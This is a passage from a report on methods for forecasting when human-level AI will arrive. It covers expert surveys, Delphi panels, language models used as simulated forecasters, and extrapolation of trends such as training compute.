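He argues for pooling on practical grounds. People will repeat one headline number whatever the researchers do, and they tend to repeat the earlier one. Among 20 articles citing the 2023 wave, he found seven that reported either date. Six gave only the date for HLMI, and one also gave the date for full automation.

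The pooled number is weak because it averages answers to two questions that respondents evidently treated as different. Its midpoint of 2073 falls between 2047 and 2116 because of how Adamczewski combined the answers. His measure of disagreement is more useful. A quarter of the pooled forecasts gave the event a 1% chance or less of happening by 2048, and another quarter gave it a 60% chance or more.

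### Who answers, and who pays

For the 2023 wave, AI Impacts tried to reach everyone who had published in 2022 at any of six leading AI venues. It found 18,459 working email addresses and got answers from 15% of them, compared with 17% the year before. Respondents received $50 or an equivalent reward, and the invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress.

A response rate of 15% is ordinary for a large survey of specialists. To check for skew, Grace and colleagues looked at public information on 369 people who answered and 589 who didn't. People working in industry were only 61% as common among those who answered, and researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average invitee. Reassuringly, expected dates varied little with seniority, though they varied more with region. People whose first degree was from Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier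 than others, and researchers in Asia were somewhat less likely to respond, so a fuller sample might have given a slightly earlier date.

Only 7.6% of respondents said they had given a great deal of thought to when HLMI would arrive, so enthusiasts for the subject don't appear to have dominated the survey. But this also means most respondents were giving fairly quick answers to a question outside their daily work. Grace and colleagues say that their respondents are experts in AI research and may lack skill in forecasting.

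The survey belongs partly to both bodies of work on AI timelines. It appears in a peer-reviewed journal, and the team registered its analysis plan in advance and published the questions and anonymised data. The funding came from Open Philanthropy, which also paid for much of the compute-based work, and from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another philanthropy. AI Impacts replies that it has little reason to please anyone because money for such surveys has been easy to find, and that much of the budget went to respondents in order to reduce bias. The public data are a better defence, since anyone can rerun the analysis, as Adamczewski did, but they offer less protection against a funder influencing which questions are asked.

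### The smaller surveys

Before 2018, three other academic surveys had asked specialists about human-level AI. They differ in target and sample, as the table shows. The table also includes the 2016 wave of the AI Impacts series for comparison.

| Survey | Respondents | Target | Even odds by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baum and others, 2009 | 21 people at an AGI conference | Human-level AI | Most expected it in the coming decades |
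| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170, over 40% from AGI groups | Most professions, at the level of a typical human | 2040 |
| Grace, 2016 | 352 authors at two machine learning conferences | Every task, better and more cheaply | 2061 |
| Walsh, 2017 | 301 AI and robotics experts | Same as Müller and Bostrom | 2061 and 2065 (two groups) |

Müller and Bostrom's survey and Walsh's are the most useful pair to compare because they cover the same target. Walsh's experts gave dates more than 20 years later, even though AI had progressed rapidly in the roughly five years between the surveys. The difference in samples probably explains this, since the AGI groups gave the earliest dates in Müller and Bostrom's survey and Walsh deliberately surveyed experts outside those groups.

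Walsh's lay respondents were 548 readers of an online article about a poker-playing program, and their median was 2039.

### The 2018 survey of conference attendees

Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, tried to fix some of these problems by changing what they forecast. Instead of using the terms HLMI, AGI or transformative AI in their questions, they asked about a share of human tasks, defining human tasks as all the different tasks that people are currently paid to do. An AI system might do half of a lawyer's tasks without replacing the lawyer. The journal version appeared in *Technological Forecasting and Social Change* in 2020 as *Forecasting extreme labor displacement*.

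They approached randomly chosen attendees at three conferences in the summer of 2018. Two were large general meetings held back to back in Stockholm, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI). The third was a smaller meeting in Prague on human-level AI, which included the annual AGI conference. They collected 406 email addresses, 286 in Stockholm and 120 in Prague, and received 164 complete answers, 119 and 45 respectively. That is a response of about 40%, far above what a mass mailing gets. (The separate rates they report for the two cities don't match these counts, which work out at about 42% for Stockholm and 37.5% for Prague.)

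Respondents first estimated the share of paid tasks that AI could feasibly do. The median estimates were 21.5% for 2018, 40% for five years later and 60% for ten years later. Individual answers covered the whole possible range, so Gruetzemacher and colleagues thought the numbers had minimal value for quantitative forecasting. The 2018 estimates were about the present, so people who disagreed must have counted tasks differently or understood "feasible" differently, and both problems carry over into their forecasts.

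Respondents then forecast when AI would reach five targets, all at or above the level of a typical human. Three were about AI systems, which could each be narrow, collectively doing 50%, 90% or 99% of human tasks. The other two were about a single broadly capable system doing 90% or 99%. For each target, respondents gave the number of years until there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of AI having reached it. These are the medians, in years from 2018.

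| Chance | 50% of tasks, many systems | 90%, many systems | 90%, one system | 99%, many systems | 99%, one system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 10 | 15 | 25 | 30 |
| 50% | 10 | 25 | 32.5 | 50 | 50 |
| 90% | 28.5 | 50 | 60 | 99 | 100 |

Moving the target from half of all tasks to 90% adds 15 years to the even-odds date, and moving it from 90% to 99% adds another 25. The respondents evidently expected the last tasks to take the longest. That helps explain why surveys that ask about "every" task or job get such late and unstable answers, since those answers depend on the few hardest cases.

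The forecasts are also suspiciously round. Respondents who think in steps of 5, 10, 25, 50 and 100 years can't express small differences between distant targets, and the median forecast for AI performing 99% of tasks is 50 years whether one system performs them or many do.

To get a full probability curve for the group, Gruetzemacher and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution to each respondent's three points, as Grace had done. They then took the median of the individual curves, as Adamczewski later did. The group curves reached a 50% chance after about 12 years for half of all tasks, 50 years for 99% of tasks by many systems and 56 years for 99% of tasks by one system, all close to the simple medians.

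Simple averages would have been much worse. The mean time to even odds was 65 years for many systems doing 90% of tasks and 61 years for one system doing the same. The second figure should not be lower, because a single system that can do 90% of tasks would also meet the first target. A few very large answers can produce such a result.

### What the medians leave out

Fifteen of the 164 respondents gave at least one answer of more than 5,000 years, which Gruetzemacher and colleagues took to mean "never". All 15 gave such an answer for both 99% targets, but only five gave one for half of all tasks. The team left these answers out of its calculations because it couldn't treat them as numbers.

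This makes the dates for the 99% targets slightly too early. If the 15 sceptics had stayed at the far end of the list, the median of all 164 answers would have been at about the 55th percentile of the other 149, which would probably have made the dates modestly later. In the 2023 wave of its own survey, AI Impacts kept people who answered "never" and entered their date as 100 million years.

The form of the questions may also have made the dates earlier. The 2018 survey asked all respondents to give years for given probabilities, and this form produced earlier dates in all three AI Impacts waves. If the survey had asked for probabilities for given years instead, the 50% dates might have been considerably later.

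### How much the conference mattered

Since the sample came from two kinds of meeting, Gruetzemacher and colleagues could measure how far forecasts depended on who was asked. They dropped seven respondents whose jobs were outside AI, such as journalists and sales staff, and used a regression to compare the remaining 157. In simplified form, it is

log(years to a 50% chance) = constant + job + region + conference + gender + error.

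For one system doing 99% of tasks, attending the Prague conference had a coefficient of −0.774 on the logarithm of the number of years. If the logs are natural, as is usual, Prague attendees gave forecasts about 54% shorter than otherwise similar people in Stockholm (e^(−0.774) ≈ 0.46), or about 23 years instead of 50.

The effect was smaller for nearer targets. For half of all tasks, the coefficient was −0.378, which makes forecasts about 31% shorter. This narrowly missed statistical significance at the 5% level. The two groups disagreed most about the distant, general kind of AI that the Prague meeting was about.

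Relative to how far off they expected the events to be, the Prague and Stockholm attendees were about equally uncertain. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also concluded that the Prague group was less uncertain, because fewer years separated its 10% and 90% dates, but a narrower range follows almost automatically from expecting everything sooner. The coefficient for the spread was −0.758, which multiplies it by about 0.47, nearly the same factor as for the date itself. A Stockholm range of 30 to 100 years, which is 70 years wide, would correspond to a Prague range about 33 years wide, around a date less than half as far away.

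The regression shows that the overall median depends on the mix of respondents. Prague attendees gave 27% of the complete answers, probably far more than the share of AI researchers who work on human-level AI, and a survey with fewer of them would have reported later dates. The regression doesn't establish whether they knew more or had chosen their field because they already expected it to succeed. Much of the disagreement is unrelated to the conference, however, since all the background factors together explained at most about 16% of the variation in even-odds dates for any target.

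A more recent comparison shows an even wider split between groups. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, asked staff at the AI company Anthropic and American adults whether AI would be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Ninety-one percent of the staff expected it, compared with 39% of the public. The staff see new models early, which is a good reason to listen to them, but they also chose to work at a company trying to build such systems.

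### The calibration questions

The 2018 survey included four questions about events due within about three years, meant to show which respondents were good forecasters. Two were about whether self-driving vehicles would be available at level 4 by the end of 2019 and at level 5 by the end of 2021. A level 4 vehicle needs no human driver within certain areas or conditions, and a level 5 vehicle needs none anywhere. The third was about the quality of the AI company DeepMind's milestones. For the fourth, the Stockholm group judged whether OpenAI's program would beat a professional team at the video game Dota 2, and the Prague group judged whether fake videos would be used to affect the coming American elections.

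Level 5 vehicles have the clearest outcome, since none were available by the end of 2021. The outcome for Level 4 is open to interpretation, because by late 2019 Waymo was carrying passengers near Phoenix with nobody at the wheel, but very few people could get such a ride. OpenAI's program lost to professionals in August 2018 and beat the reigning world champions in April 2019, so the right answer depends on the deadline. The questions about fake videos and DeepMind are even harder to settle, because they require judging influence or quality.

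Even with clear outcomes, four questions would be too few to measure calibration well. A respondent who gave 70% to an event that didn't happen may have been badly wrong or just unlucky. The 2019 paper also doesn't include respondents' probabilities, so readers can't use it to compare the two conferences.

Most of the outcomes weren't known when Gruetzemacher and colleagues did their analysis, so they tried a shortcut they called naive calibration. They assumed that nobody without inside information should give a 0% or 100% chance to an uncertain future event. Of the 157 experts, 41 (26%) had done so at least once.

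They then added this split to the regression. It made no clear difference to the even-odds dates, and the Prague attendees still expected the more demanding targets much sooner. The spread of forecasts for the 99% targets did differ between the groups. For one system doing 99% of tasks, one group's range was about 1.8 times as wide as the other's. The paper doesn't specify which group had the wider range, though one would expect narrower ranges from the people who had claimed certainty. Gruetzemacher and colleagues called the result inconclusive and recommended testing the shortcut in a better-designed experiment.

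## Running a Delphi study on AI

Unlike an ordinary survey, a Delphi study lets respondents who expect HLMI in ten years compare reasons with those who expect it in a hundred before they all answer again. The method goes back to 1953, when Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer added repeated rounds and controlled feedback to the RAND Corporation's earlier work on combining opinions. It became popular after Helmer and Theodore Gordon used it to forecast technological events. *The Delphi Method* (Dalkey, 1969) described a very large increase in its use over the previous three years, mostly by companies that wanted technology forecasts.

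Dalkey thought meetings were a poor way to find out what a group knows. The most talkative person has too much influence, although Dalkey saw "very little correlation between pressure of speech and knowledge." Much of the talk has nothing to do with the problem, and people give in to the majority.

### The steps

The organisers start by listing the kinds of knowledge needed to answer the question. Gruetzemacher advises finding the most knowledgeable people for the essential viewpoints and using less expert people or published sources for the rest. *Expert Opinions in Forecasting* (Rowe and Wright, 2001) recommends 5 to 20 panelists from different specialities. But the evidence on panel size is thin. Two experiments with groups of 3 to 11 people found no clear difference in accuracy. Dalkey took medians of randomly chosen sets of individual answers and found that the error kept falling up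 to 29 people, the most he tried.

A classical Delphi study starts with an open round in which panelists say which issues matter. The organisers then turn their replies into a questionnaire. Most researchers skip this round and write the questions themselves, which is quicker but may force panelists to answer questions they consider badly chosen.

Panelists then answer in private. A facilitator sends everyone the group's median and its quartiles, the two values that enclose the middle half of the answers. In the classical version, only panelists outside the quartiles have to explain their answers. Rowe and Wright tentatively recommend collecting reasons from everybody, because two people can give the same date for different reasons. If panelists are estimating probabilities, the facilitator can also ask for the chance that the event won't happen and point out any pair that doesn't add up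 to 100%.

The panel answers again, and the facilitator repeats the process until the answers stop changing much. The panelists may still disagree widely at that point, but Rowe and Wright think it is a mistake to add rounds just to force agreement. They think three structured rounds are usually enough. In one experiment accuracy improved up to the fourth round, and in another it peaked at the third and then fell.

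The final forecast is usually the median of the last round, with every panelist counting equally. Giving the best forecasters more weight would make sense if anyone could identify them, but several studies found no relationship between self-rated and actual expertise.

### An invented example

Suppose seven panelists forecast the year when a robot will first be able to clean and tidy any ordinary kitchen without help. The table, whose dates are all invented, shows two possible second rounds, one in which the panelists have read each other's reasons and one in which they have seen only the median and quartiles.

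| Panelist | Round 1 | Round 2, with reasons | Round 2, numbers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2028 | 2035 | 2032 |
| B | 2030 | 2036 | 2033 |
| C | 2034 | 2039 | 2035 |
| D | 2036 | 2041 | 2036 |
| E | 2040 | 2042 | 2038 |
| F | 2050 | 2046 | 2043 |
| G | 2070 | 2055 | 2053 |
| **Median** | 2036 | 2041 | 2036 |
| **Gap between quartiles (B to F)** | 20 years | 10 years | 10 years |

In the version with reasons, F, who builds robot hands, explains that their touch sensors wear out within weeks and that nobody is close to a better design. The first five panelists didn't know this, so they move their dates later. A describes a trial in which robots coped well with unfamiliar kitchens, which persuades F and G to move their dates earlier.

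In the other version nobody learns anything about robots. Each panelist just moves halfway towards the median. If x is a panelist's first date, m the median and c the share of the distance that everyone moves, then

new date = x + c(m − x).

The gap between the quartiles shrinks to (1 − c) times its old size, and the median stays the same. With c = ½, a 20-year gap becomes 10 years.

The two panels ended with the same gap, even though they hadn't made equal progress. The median moved in only one of them, but that isn't a reliable test of progress. Good reasons on both sides can cancel out and leave the median unchanged, and a persuasive panelist who is wrong can shift it. The facilitator has to read the panelists' reasons and check whether those who changed their dates had learned something.

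Moving towards the median can be sensible for a panelist who knows little about the subject, but it makes the group look more certain without giving it any more information. In Dalkey's experiments, the average error rose with the spread of the first-round answers, so a wide spread was a useful warning. Conformity in later rounds can narrow the spread and hide that warning.

### How accurate the method is

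Rowe and Wright counted 16 studies that compared Delphi with a plain average of separate estimates, often the average of the panel's own first round. Delphi was more accurate in 12, less accurate in two and about equal in two. This tally overstates the evidence for Delphi, because only five of the 12 were clear, statistically significant improvements, and two of those five may have come from the same data. The other seven were small, mixed or limited to certain conditions.

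Some of the improvement may also come from thinking about a question twice. In two experiments, a comparison group estimated again without any feedback and did as well as the Delphi panels or better. But most experiments have given people only averages as feedback. In 1996, Rowe and Wright compared second rounds in which people saw averages, reasons or no feedback, and forecasts improved most among those who saw reasons. These people changed their answers less often than the others, but their changes tended to bring them closer to the truth.

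Delphi has a better record against ordinary meetings, with five studies favouring it, one favouring meetings and a few showing no clear winner. Dalkey's 1968 RAND experiments used 14 groups of students and about 350 almanac questions. Discussion made the group's estimate worse more often than not, and anonymous feedback usually made it better.

Green, Armstrong and Graefe (2007), in *Methods to Elicit Forecasts from Groups*, knew of no experiment that compared Delphi's accuracy with that of prediction markets. Graefe and Armstrong (2010) then ran one for *Comparing face-to-face meetings, nominal groups, Delphi and prediction markets*, randomly assigning 227 students to 44 small groups that estimated ten percentages, such as the share of Americans aged 65 or over in 2000. On average, the Delphi groups were off by 5.62 percentage points, the nominal groups (whose members estimate alone, talk,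 and then estimate alone again) by 5.92, the markets by 7.07 and the ordinary meetings by 7.21.

The overall differences between the four methods were not statistically significant, but Delphi was the only one of the three structured methods that did significantly better than a plain average of its members' first estimates. The experiment was a hard test for markets because most had only four to six traders. Green and colleagues expected markets to do best with many participants and short-term questions that have clear answers. Delphi doesn't need these conditions, so researchers can use it to forecast AGI, whereas a market on AGI might not pay out for decades.

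The experiments on Delphi are not enough to show how accurately a panel would date HLMI. Most used students, and many used almanac questions, whose answers are already known. Two older experiments in Rowe and Wright's review are closer to AI forecasting. In one, forecasts of when an event would happen became more accurate over the rounds, but forecasts of whether it would happen did not. In the other, Delphi was more accurate than meetings on almanac questions and less accurate on forecasts, though the forecasts may have been harder.

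A third result is that panels of computing staff and naval personnel became more accurate over the rounds on questions in their own fields and less accurate on questions outside them. It is unclear who counts as an expert on AI 20 years from now, because predicting that far ahead may be outside everyone's field, even that of AI researchers. Green and colleagues warn that a misinformed panel will "add only confidence to their ignorance." Graefe and Armstrong's results give this worry some support. Of the four groups, the Delphi participants were the most confident in their answers, but they were not significantly more accurate overall.

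### Delphi studies of AI

Researchers have seldom used Delphi to date the arrival of general AI. Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025), in *Governing rapid technological change*, found that most Delphi studies of AI deal with particular sectors, such as healthcare, education or manufacturing. For *The Future of Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Services by 2030*, 27 specialists spent three rounds considering how AI might affect their field, and failed to agree on seven items. The polling company Ipsos began a British study in February 2024 by interviewing 22 AI specialists about how AI would change the skills people need. *Brace for Impact* (2024) uses a Delphi process to explore AI and geopolitics up to 2040. Studies with a fixed horizon forecast what the world will be like by a certain year, so they don't produce timelines.

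Gruetzemacher's 2020 dissertation, *Forecasting Transformative AI*, used Delphi at an earlier stage of forecasting, to collect good questions for prediction markets and tournaments. The study forecast no dates, but it led to the 2021 research agenda.

A much larger panel of 272 experts rated the probability and severity of 24 AI risks over three rounds in late 2025 for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Their probabilities are forecasts of harm, which could be useful to a government that is not interested in whether a system counts as AGI.

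#### The Millennium Project's real-time Delphi

The Millennium Project's *Requirements for Global Governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2024) used a real-time Delphi, which has no separate rounds. Participants answer on a website, read other people's comments and edit their own answers as often as they like until the deadline. The study ran from 15 November to 31 December 2023 and built on an earlier phase in which 55 AGI experts answered 22 questions. Green and colleagues called real-time Delphi promising in 2007, but nobody had evaluated it by then.

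The Millennium Project describes the study as a survey of 335 people from 65 countries. According to the 2024 report, 338 people signed in and 229 of them answered at least one question, so about a third of the advertised participants answered none.

Participants considered 41 possible requirements for governing AGI. Among the first seven, the most popular was a way for people and automatic systems to turn an AGI off when it breaks its operating rules. 70% of participants rated this requirement 9 or 10 out of 10, and 57% gave the same rating to compliance with a possible United Nations convention. The least popular of the seven was continuous auditing through software embedded in the AGI, at 29%. The summary's recommendations for developers include this auditing without its score, so readers could easily assume the panel strongly supported it.

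The participants also rated five models of global governance. A body of governments, companies and other groups, assisted by narrow AI systems, did best, with 51% rating its effectiveness high or very high. The figure was 47% for a UN agency that shared some work with other international bodies, and 45% for a decentralised AGI that nobody owns. These last two models are nearly opposite, and the percentages alone don't show whether the panel was split between them or many participants thought both could work.

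One participant wrote that there was a 90% chance that within six years there would be a "singularity event", after which AI would set its own goals beyond human control. This forecast appears only as a comment in a study whose questions were about rules and institutions.

#### A policy Delphi on European regulation

A policy Delphi is designed to set out the options and the reasons people disagree about them, rather than to produce consensus. Murray Turoff described the design in 1970. Ojanen and colleagues used it in mid-2024 to study European AI regulation. They invited 203 experts, and 29 took part in at least one of two rounds. Most were policymakers, academics or people from think tanks and other nonprofits.

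The study asked separately how desirable and how likely each development was, which was useful because the researchers could otherwise have mistaken hopes for forecasts, or the reverse. In the first round, 86% of the panel wanted strong global instruments for governing AI by the end of the decade, but only 28% thought them likely. About 81% expected AI to develop too fast for governments over the next ten years, which nearly everyone considered undesirable.

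The second round was about making European law last as the technology changes. About 84% of the panel considered it important to give regulators enough resources for enforcement. Regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test products under supervision, came last of six options, though half the panel still rated them important. Ojanen and colleagues concluded that enforcement would matter more than clever drafting. They also noted that the shortage of industry respondents may have made the panel unusually trusting of formal regulation. Companies supplied only three of the 41 responses across the two rounds.

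### Dropout, vague questions and false consensus

Most of these difficulties are old. Harold Sackman's *Delphi Critique*, from the mid-1970s, criticized Delphi studies for vague questions, unsystematic choice of experts, snap judgments on complex issues and group suggestion that was mistaken for real consensus. It also cited considerable evidence that experts and laypeople usually gave indistinguishable answers. Rowe and Wright view the method more favorably, but they accept that researchers often run it badly.

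When people drop out, a panel can seem to move towards consensus even though nobody has changed their mind. Suppose F and G, who gave the two latest dates in the robot example, leave after the first round and the other five repeat their answers. The median falls from 2036 to 2034, and the gap between the earliest and latest dates shrinks from 42 years to 12. Comparing the first-round answers of the people who left with those of the people who stayed would reveal the problem.

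According to *The Human-AI Hybrid Delphi Model* (2025), some Delphi studies have lost more than 90% of their participants. Rowe and Wright recommend few rounds, partly for this reason. Ojanen and colleagues lost ten of their 22 first-round respondents but added seven new people in the second round. They found no systematic difference between the ratings of returning and new respondents. Adding new people kept the range of views wide, but the second round couldn't show whether discussion had changed anyone's mind, especially since its questions were different and the panel had seen only general findings from the first.

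Choosing panelists who know different things matters more than recruiting many of them. Two hundred people who have read the same papers may know little more than ten. Green and colleagues say that a one-round survey is enough when all the experts draw on the same knowledge. Someone who understands electricity supply or factory automation might add more to an AGI forecast than another machine learning researcher.

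Vague wording can make people seem to agree when they have different things in mind. Rowe and Wright give the example of a 1940 survey in which 96% of people said they believed in freedom of speech, but only 22% did when the question mentioned letting radicals hold meetings. The word "radicals" was loaded, but the longer question also made clear what people were agreeing to. The usual remedy is a short, neutral definition, preferably tested on a few people first. Testing can still miss problems. Ojanen and colleagues discussed their questions with experts in Brussels beforehand, but respondents still found the ranking questions hard to answer, so the team dropped that format in the second round.

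The definition of consensus can also mislead. In the European study, "high consensus" meant that more than 80% of the panel had chosen one of two neighbouring points on a five-point scale. One statement, that governments would severely restrict larger AI models for safety reasons in the next few years, qualified because 41% called it unlikely and another 41% chose the neutral midpoint, even though only the first group took a side. Publishing the full distribution, as Ojanen and colleagues did, lets readers see such splits.

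Organisers can also build disagreement into the procedure. Gruetzemacher cites Goodwin and Wright's finding that combining Delphi with elements of devil's advocacy, in which someone argues against the emerging view, can help groups anticipate rare events. Long discussion doesn't have to end in conformity either. Sarma and colleagues note that participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament still disagreed substantially about AI risk after months of structured debate.

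### Language models as panelists

Simulated experts don't drop out of a study, and organisers can create as many as they like with a language model. *The Human-AI Hybrid Delphi Model* keeps human experts in charge and uses generative AI to help organise and analyse their responses, partly because a human facilitator's framing can distort the feedback. *An LLM-based Delphi Study to Predict GenAI Evolution* (2025) goes further and replaces the experts with text from language models. It forecast the future of generative AI to test a method that might one day make long-range forecasts without human experts.

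In *Scalable Delphi* (2026), language models play both the panelists and the mediator. Each simulated expert gets a written persona and the same evidence. It produces an estimate with reasons, and the mediator summarises the numbers and the main arguments for higher and lower values. In simplified notation, the estimate of panelist j in round r is

q(j, r) = M(question, evidence, persona j, feedback from round r − 1),

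where M is the language model. The only difference built into the panelists is the persona. Two human experts bring different careers and different private knowledge, whereas two personas draw on the same model and may share its mistakes. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) describes a panel with the same weakness. It consists of 50 simulated experts in 40 roles, including futurists and economists, all running on OpenAI's small GPT-4o-mini model.

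*The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025) tested how much the variety of models matters. Three different frontier models became significantly more accurate after reviewing each other's forecasts, but copies of the same model did not improve. Giving the models extra background information made no difference, which is surprising if discussion helps by sharing information. The result suggests that organisers should use several different models rather than rely on a long list of job titles.

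*AI Predicts AGI* (Davide, Torre and colleagues, 2024) asked 16 language models for the probability of AGI by 2030. The answers ranged from 3% to 47.6%, with a median of 12.5%. In a peer review rather than a full Delphi study, the models then scored all the forecasts, including their own, against a set of criteria.

Davide and colleagues thought the median agreed closely with Grace's survey of AI researchers, which gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027. But the two dates are three years apart, and the targets differ. The models' training data may also have included articles about earlier surveys, in which case their forecasts partly reflected the experts' opinions. Davide and colleagues then adjusted the weights of the 16 models to bring their forecast closer to the experts', so a close match after that step is no evidence of accuracy.

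The reviewers were fairly consistent, with an agreement score of 0.79 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but it is less clear what they were rewarding. The model with the best reviews, pplx-70b-online, had the lowest rating of the 16 on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on people's preferences between answers. The model with the worst reviews, Gemini 1.5 Pro, had the third-highest rating. Nobody can check which of them forecast AGI better until the end of 2030.

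## Extrapolating measured trends, including computing power

Extrapolating a trend doesn't require a panel, but the forecaster's opinions still affect the forecast, because she has to choose the quantity to extrapolate, the shape of the curve and the level at which she expects something important to happen. In the 2021 research agenda, Gruetzemacher and colleagues call extrapolation the simplest forecasting technique and one of the most valuable. They consider the hard part to be finding an indicator that has enough data and measures something decision makers need to know.

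### Choosing an indicator

Chess ratings meet all three of Gruetzemacher's conditions for a technology indicator. The usual candidates for AI in general each miss at least one.

| Indicator | Measures what AI can do? | Applies to old and new versions? | Enough history? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | No, it is an input | Yes for trained models, no for hand-written programs or people | Yes, decades |
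| Benchmark scores | Yes, for the skill in the test | Only until models reach the top of the scale | Usually a few years at most |
| Publication counts | No, they measure research activity | Loosely | Yes, decades |

Records of training compute go back a long way and use a single unit, but a company can put ten times as much compute into a badly designed model and gain little. Benchmarks come closer to measuring what people care about, but *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) found that models reach the top of most benchmarks within years or even months of their introduction. Scores on particular tasks also tend to rise in jumps. Measures less tied to particular tasks, such as how well a model predicts text, improve more smoothly, but nobody knows exactly how a given improvement will affect performance on future tasks.

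Gordon Moore also had to choose which measure to extrapolate when he was at Fairchild Semiconductor in the 1960s. According to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, he tracked several, including the cost per transistor, the number of pins and the speed of the logic, and after several years found that the number of transistors per chip followed a neat curve. The semiconductor industry later wrote that curve into its official roadmap. Moore's law therefore makes extrapolation look slightly more reliable than it is, because Moore noticed which quantity fitted and chipmakers then worked to keep it on the curve.

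### Why the chess forecast worked

The success that forecasters usually cite is Russell and Norvig's extrapolation of chess ratings, which gave the right year for a program to overtake the best human player. Chess uses the Elo system, in which the gap between two ratings predicts the result of a game. If players A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, then

A's expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)),

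where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. A lead of 200 points gives an expected score of about 0.76, whether the players are club amateurs or grandmasters. A 200-point rise therefore means much the same thing anywhere on the chart, and the world champion's rating gave the line a definite place to stop.

Forecasters of general AI have no comparable scale and no defined endpoint. The chess forecast is also a single case, and people retell it partly because it came true. Gruetzemacher and colleagues treat it as an exception to a poor forecasting record.

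### How fast the error grows

Better evidence comes from studies of many technologies at once. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, collected cost and production data on 62 technologies and tested six formulas by hindcasting, which means fitting each formula to the data up to some past date and comparing its forecast with what happened next. The best formula was Wright's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles. A generalised Moore's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each year, did nearly as well. Production tended to grow exponentially, which makes the two laws hard to tell apart.

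Farmer and Lafond (2016), in *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?*, worked out how wrong such a forecast is likely to be. In their model, the logarithm of a technology's cost changes each year by an average amount plus a random shock. Let K be the standard deviation of the shocks, m the number of past yearly changes available for estimating the average, and τ the number of years ahead. In the simplest version,

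variance of the forecast error = K²(τ + τ²/m).

The τ term comes from future shocks, which accumulate over time. The τ²/m term comes from error in the estimated slope, which matters more the further the forecaster extends the line. The shorter the record, the larger this second term becomes, until it dominates.

Suppose the logarithm of a product's cost falls by an average of 0.10 a year, the yearly shocks have a standard deviation of K = 0.15, and the forecaster has data on 30 past changes. Ten years ahead, the variance is 0.15² × (10 + 100/30), or about 0.30, so the standard deviation is about 0.55. The central forecast is a cost of 37% of today's, with a 95% range from about 13% to 108%. The product therefore has a small chance of costing more in ten years than it does now, even though it has been getting cheaper for 30 years. With only six past changes, the range widens to between 8%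 and 168%, and a stricter calculation would widen it further because six changes are too few to estimate K well.

Farmer and Lafond tested their approach on 53 technologies. Shocks in one year tended to carry over into the next, so they added a correction that increases the predicted errors, and the corrected formula matched the hindcasts well. The formula still assumes that the process generating the past data continues, and it has no term for a technology losing its funding or switching to a new method.

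Gruetzemacher and colleagues accepted that Nagy's group had shown that extrapolation is effective for technology, but they knew of no evidence that this applies to AI. Cost per unit is also easier to extrapolate than ability. Gruetzemacher quotes a stronger view from the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, who thought that "simply extrapolating past trends will be misleading".

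### Papers, test questions and several inputs

Bibliometric methods count and map publications, citations and patents. A related set of techniques, tech mining, extracts indicators from patent databases and the internet. Gruetzemacher notes that one handbook proposes nearly 200 such indicators. Researchers have used these data to compare institutions' performance in AI research and to look for fields about to grow quickly. The six people on the agenda's panel who rated the importance of this work disagreed, giving it a mean of 3.67 out of 5 with a standard deviation of 1.51. It has probably become less useful for AI since then, because so much of the important research now happens inside companies that don't publish it.

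Item response theory comes from human testing and tackles the problem of benchmarks that wear out. It estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each question together, from who got what right. In the common two-parameter version, the probability that model i answers question j correctly is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a_j(θ_i − b_j))),

where θ_i is the model's ability, b_j the question's difficulty and a_j how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. This is close to the Elo formula, with a question in place of the opponent. As long as some models have taken both an old test and a new one, the method can put everything on one scale.

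Only two of the agenda's panelists rated item response theory, and both gave it 3 for importance. Ho and colleagues have since built a related method for whole benchmarks, which underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index, a widely used measure of overall model ability. But the scale has no natural unit. For a mathematics index of the same kind, Epoch AI fixed two models at 130 and 150 and measured the rest against them. A higher score on such a scale means a model has improved, but nobody can say what score it would need to do a job such as running a company.

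In *Modeling Progress in AI* (2016), Miles Brundage proposed that forecasters model what drives progress by accounting for how faster hardware and better algorithms work together, the human labour that goes into making AI systems work, and the way advances in one subfield help another. He also outlined how to adapt such models to questions about unemployment. The paper was a research plan and gave no dates. Four years later, Gruetzemacher and colleagues still found few similar attempts.

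Recent measurements support his view that one input isn't enough. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026), Patel and Han took a publicly known recipe for training a language model and a public collection of training text from each year between 2019 and 2025. They trained small models on combinations of the two and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At a fixed amount of compute, better data had made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs had made it 3.7 times as efficient. A forecaster who tracked only compute would have missed both gains. The largest of these experiments used about 10¹⁹ calculations, millions of times fewer than the biggest commercial runs, so the exact ratio may not hold at that scale.

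### The ten-year compute forecast of 2018

In May 2018 Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI published *AI and Compute*, which charted the training compute behind landmark AI systems since 2012. That compute had grown roughly exponentially, doubling every 3.5 months. They argued that AI advances through better algorithms, more data and more compute, and that compute is the easiest of these to measure.

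That summer, Gruetzemacher and colleagues showed the chart to the AI researchers in their conference survey and asked for the probability that the trend would continue for five years and for ten. The combined forecast gave it a better than 75% chance of lasting ten. But a ten-year run would mean

120 months / 3.5 months ≈ 34 doublings,

and 34 doublings multiply the starting amount by about 17 billion. Keeping the fraction of a doubling left over makes it about 21 billion.

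#### The cost objection

Training runs were growing far faster than chips were improving, so they were becoming more expensive. Suppose the largest run of 2018 cost $10 million and the price of a calculation halved every two years, falling to 1/32 of its 2018 level by 2028. A run 21 billion times larger would then still cost more than $6,000 trillion, dozens of times the yearly output of the world economy.

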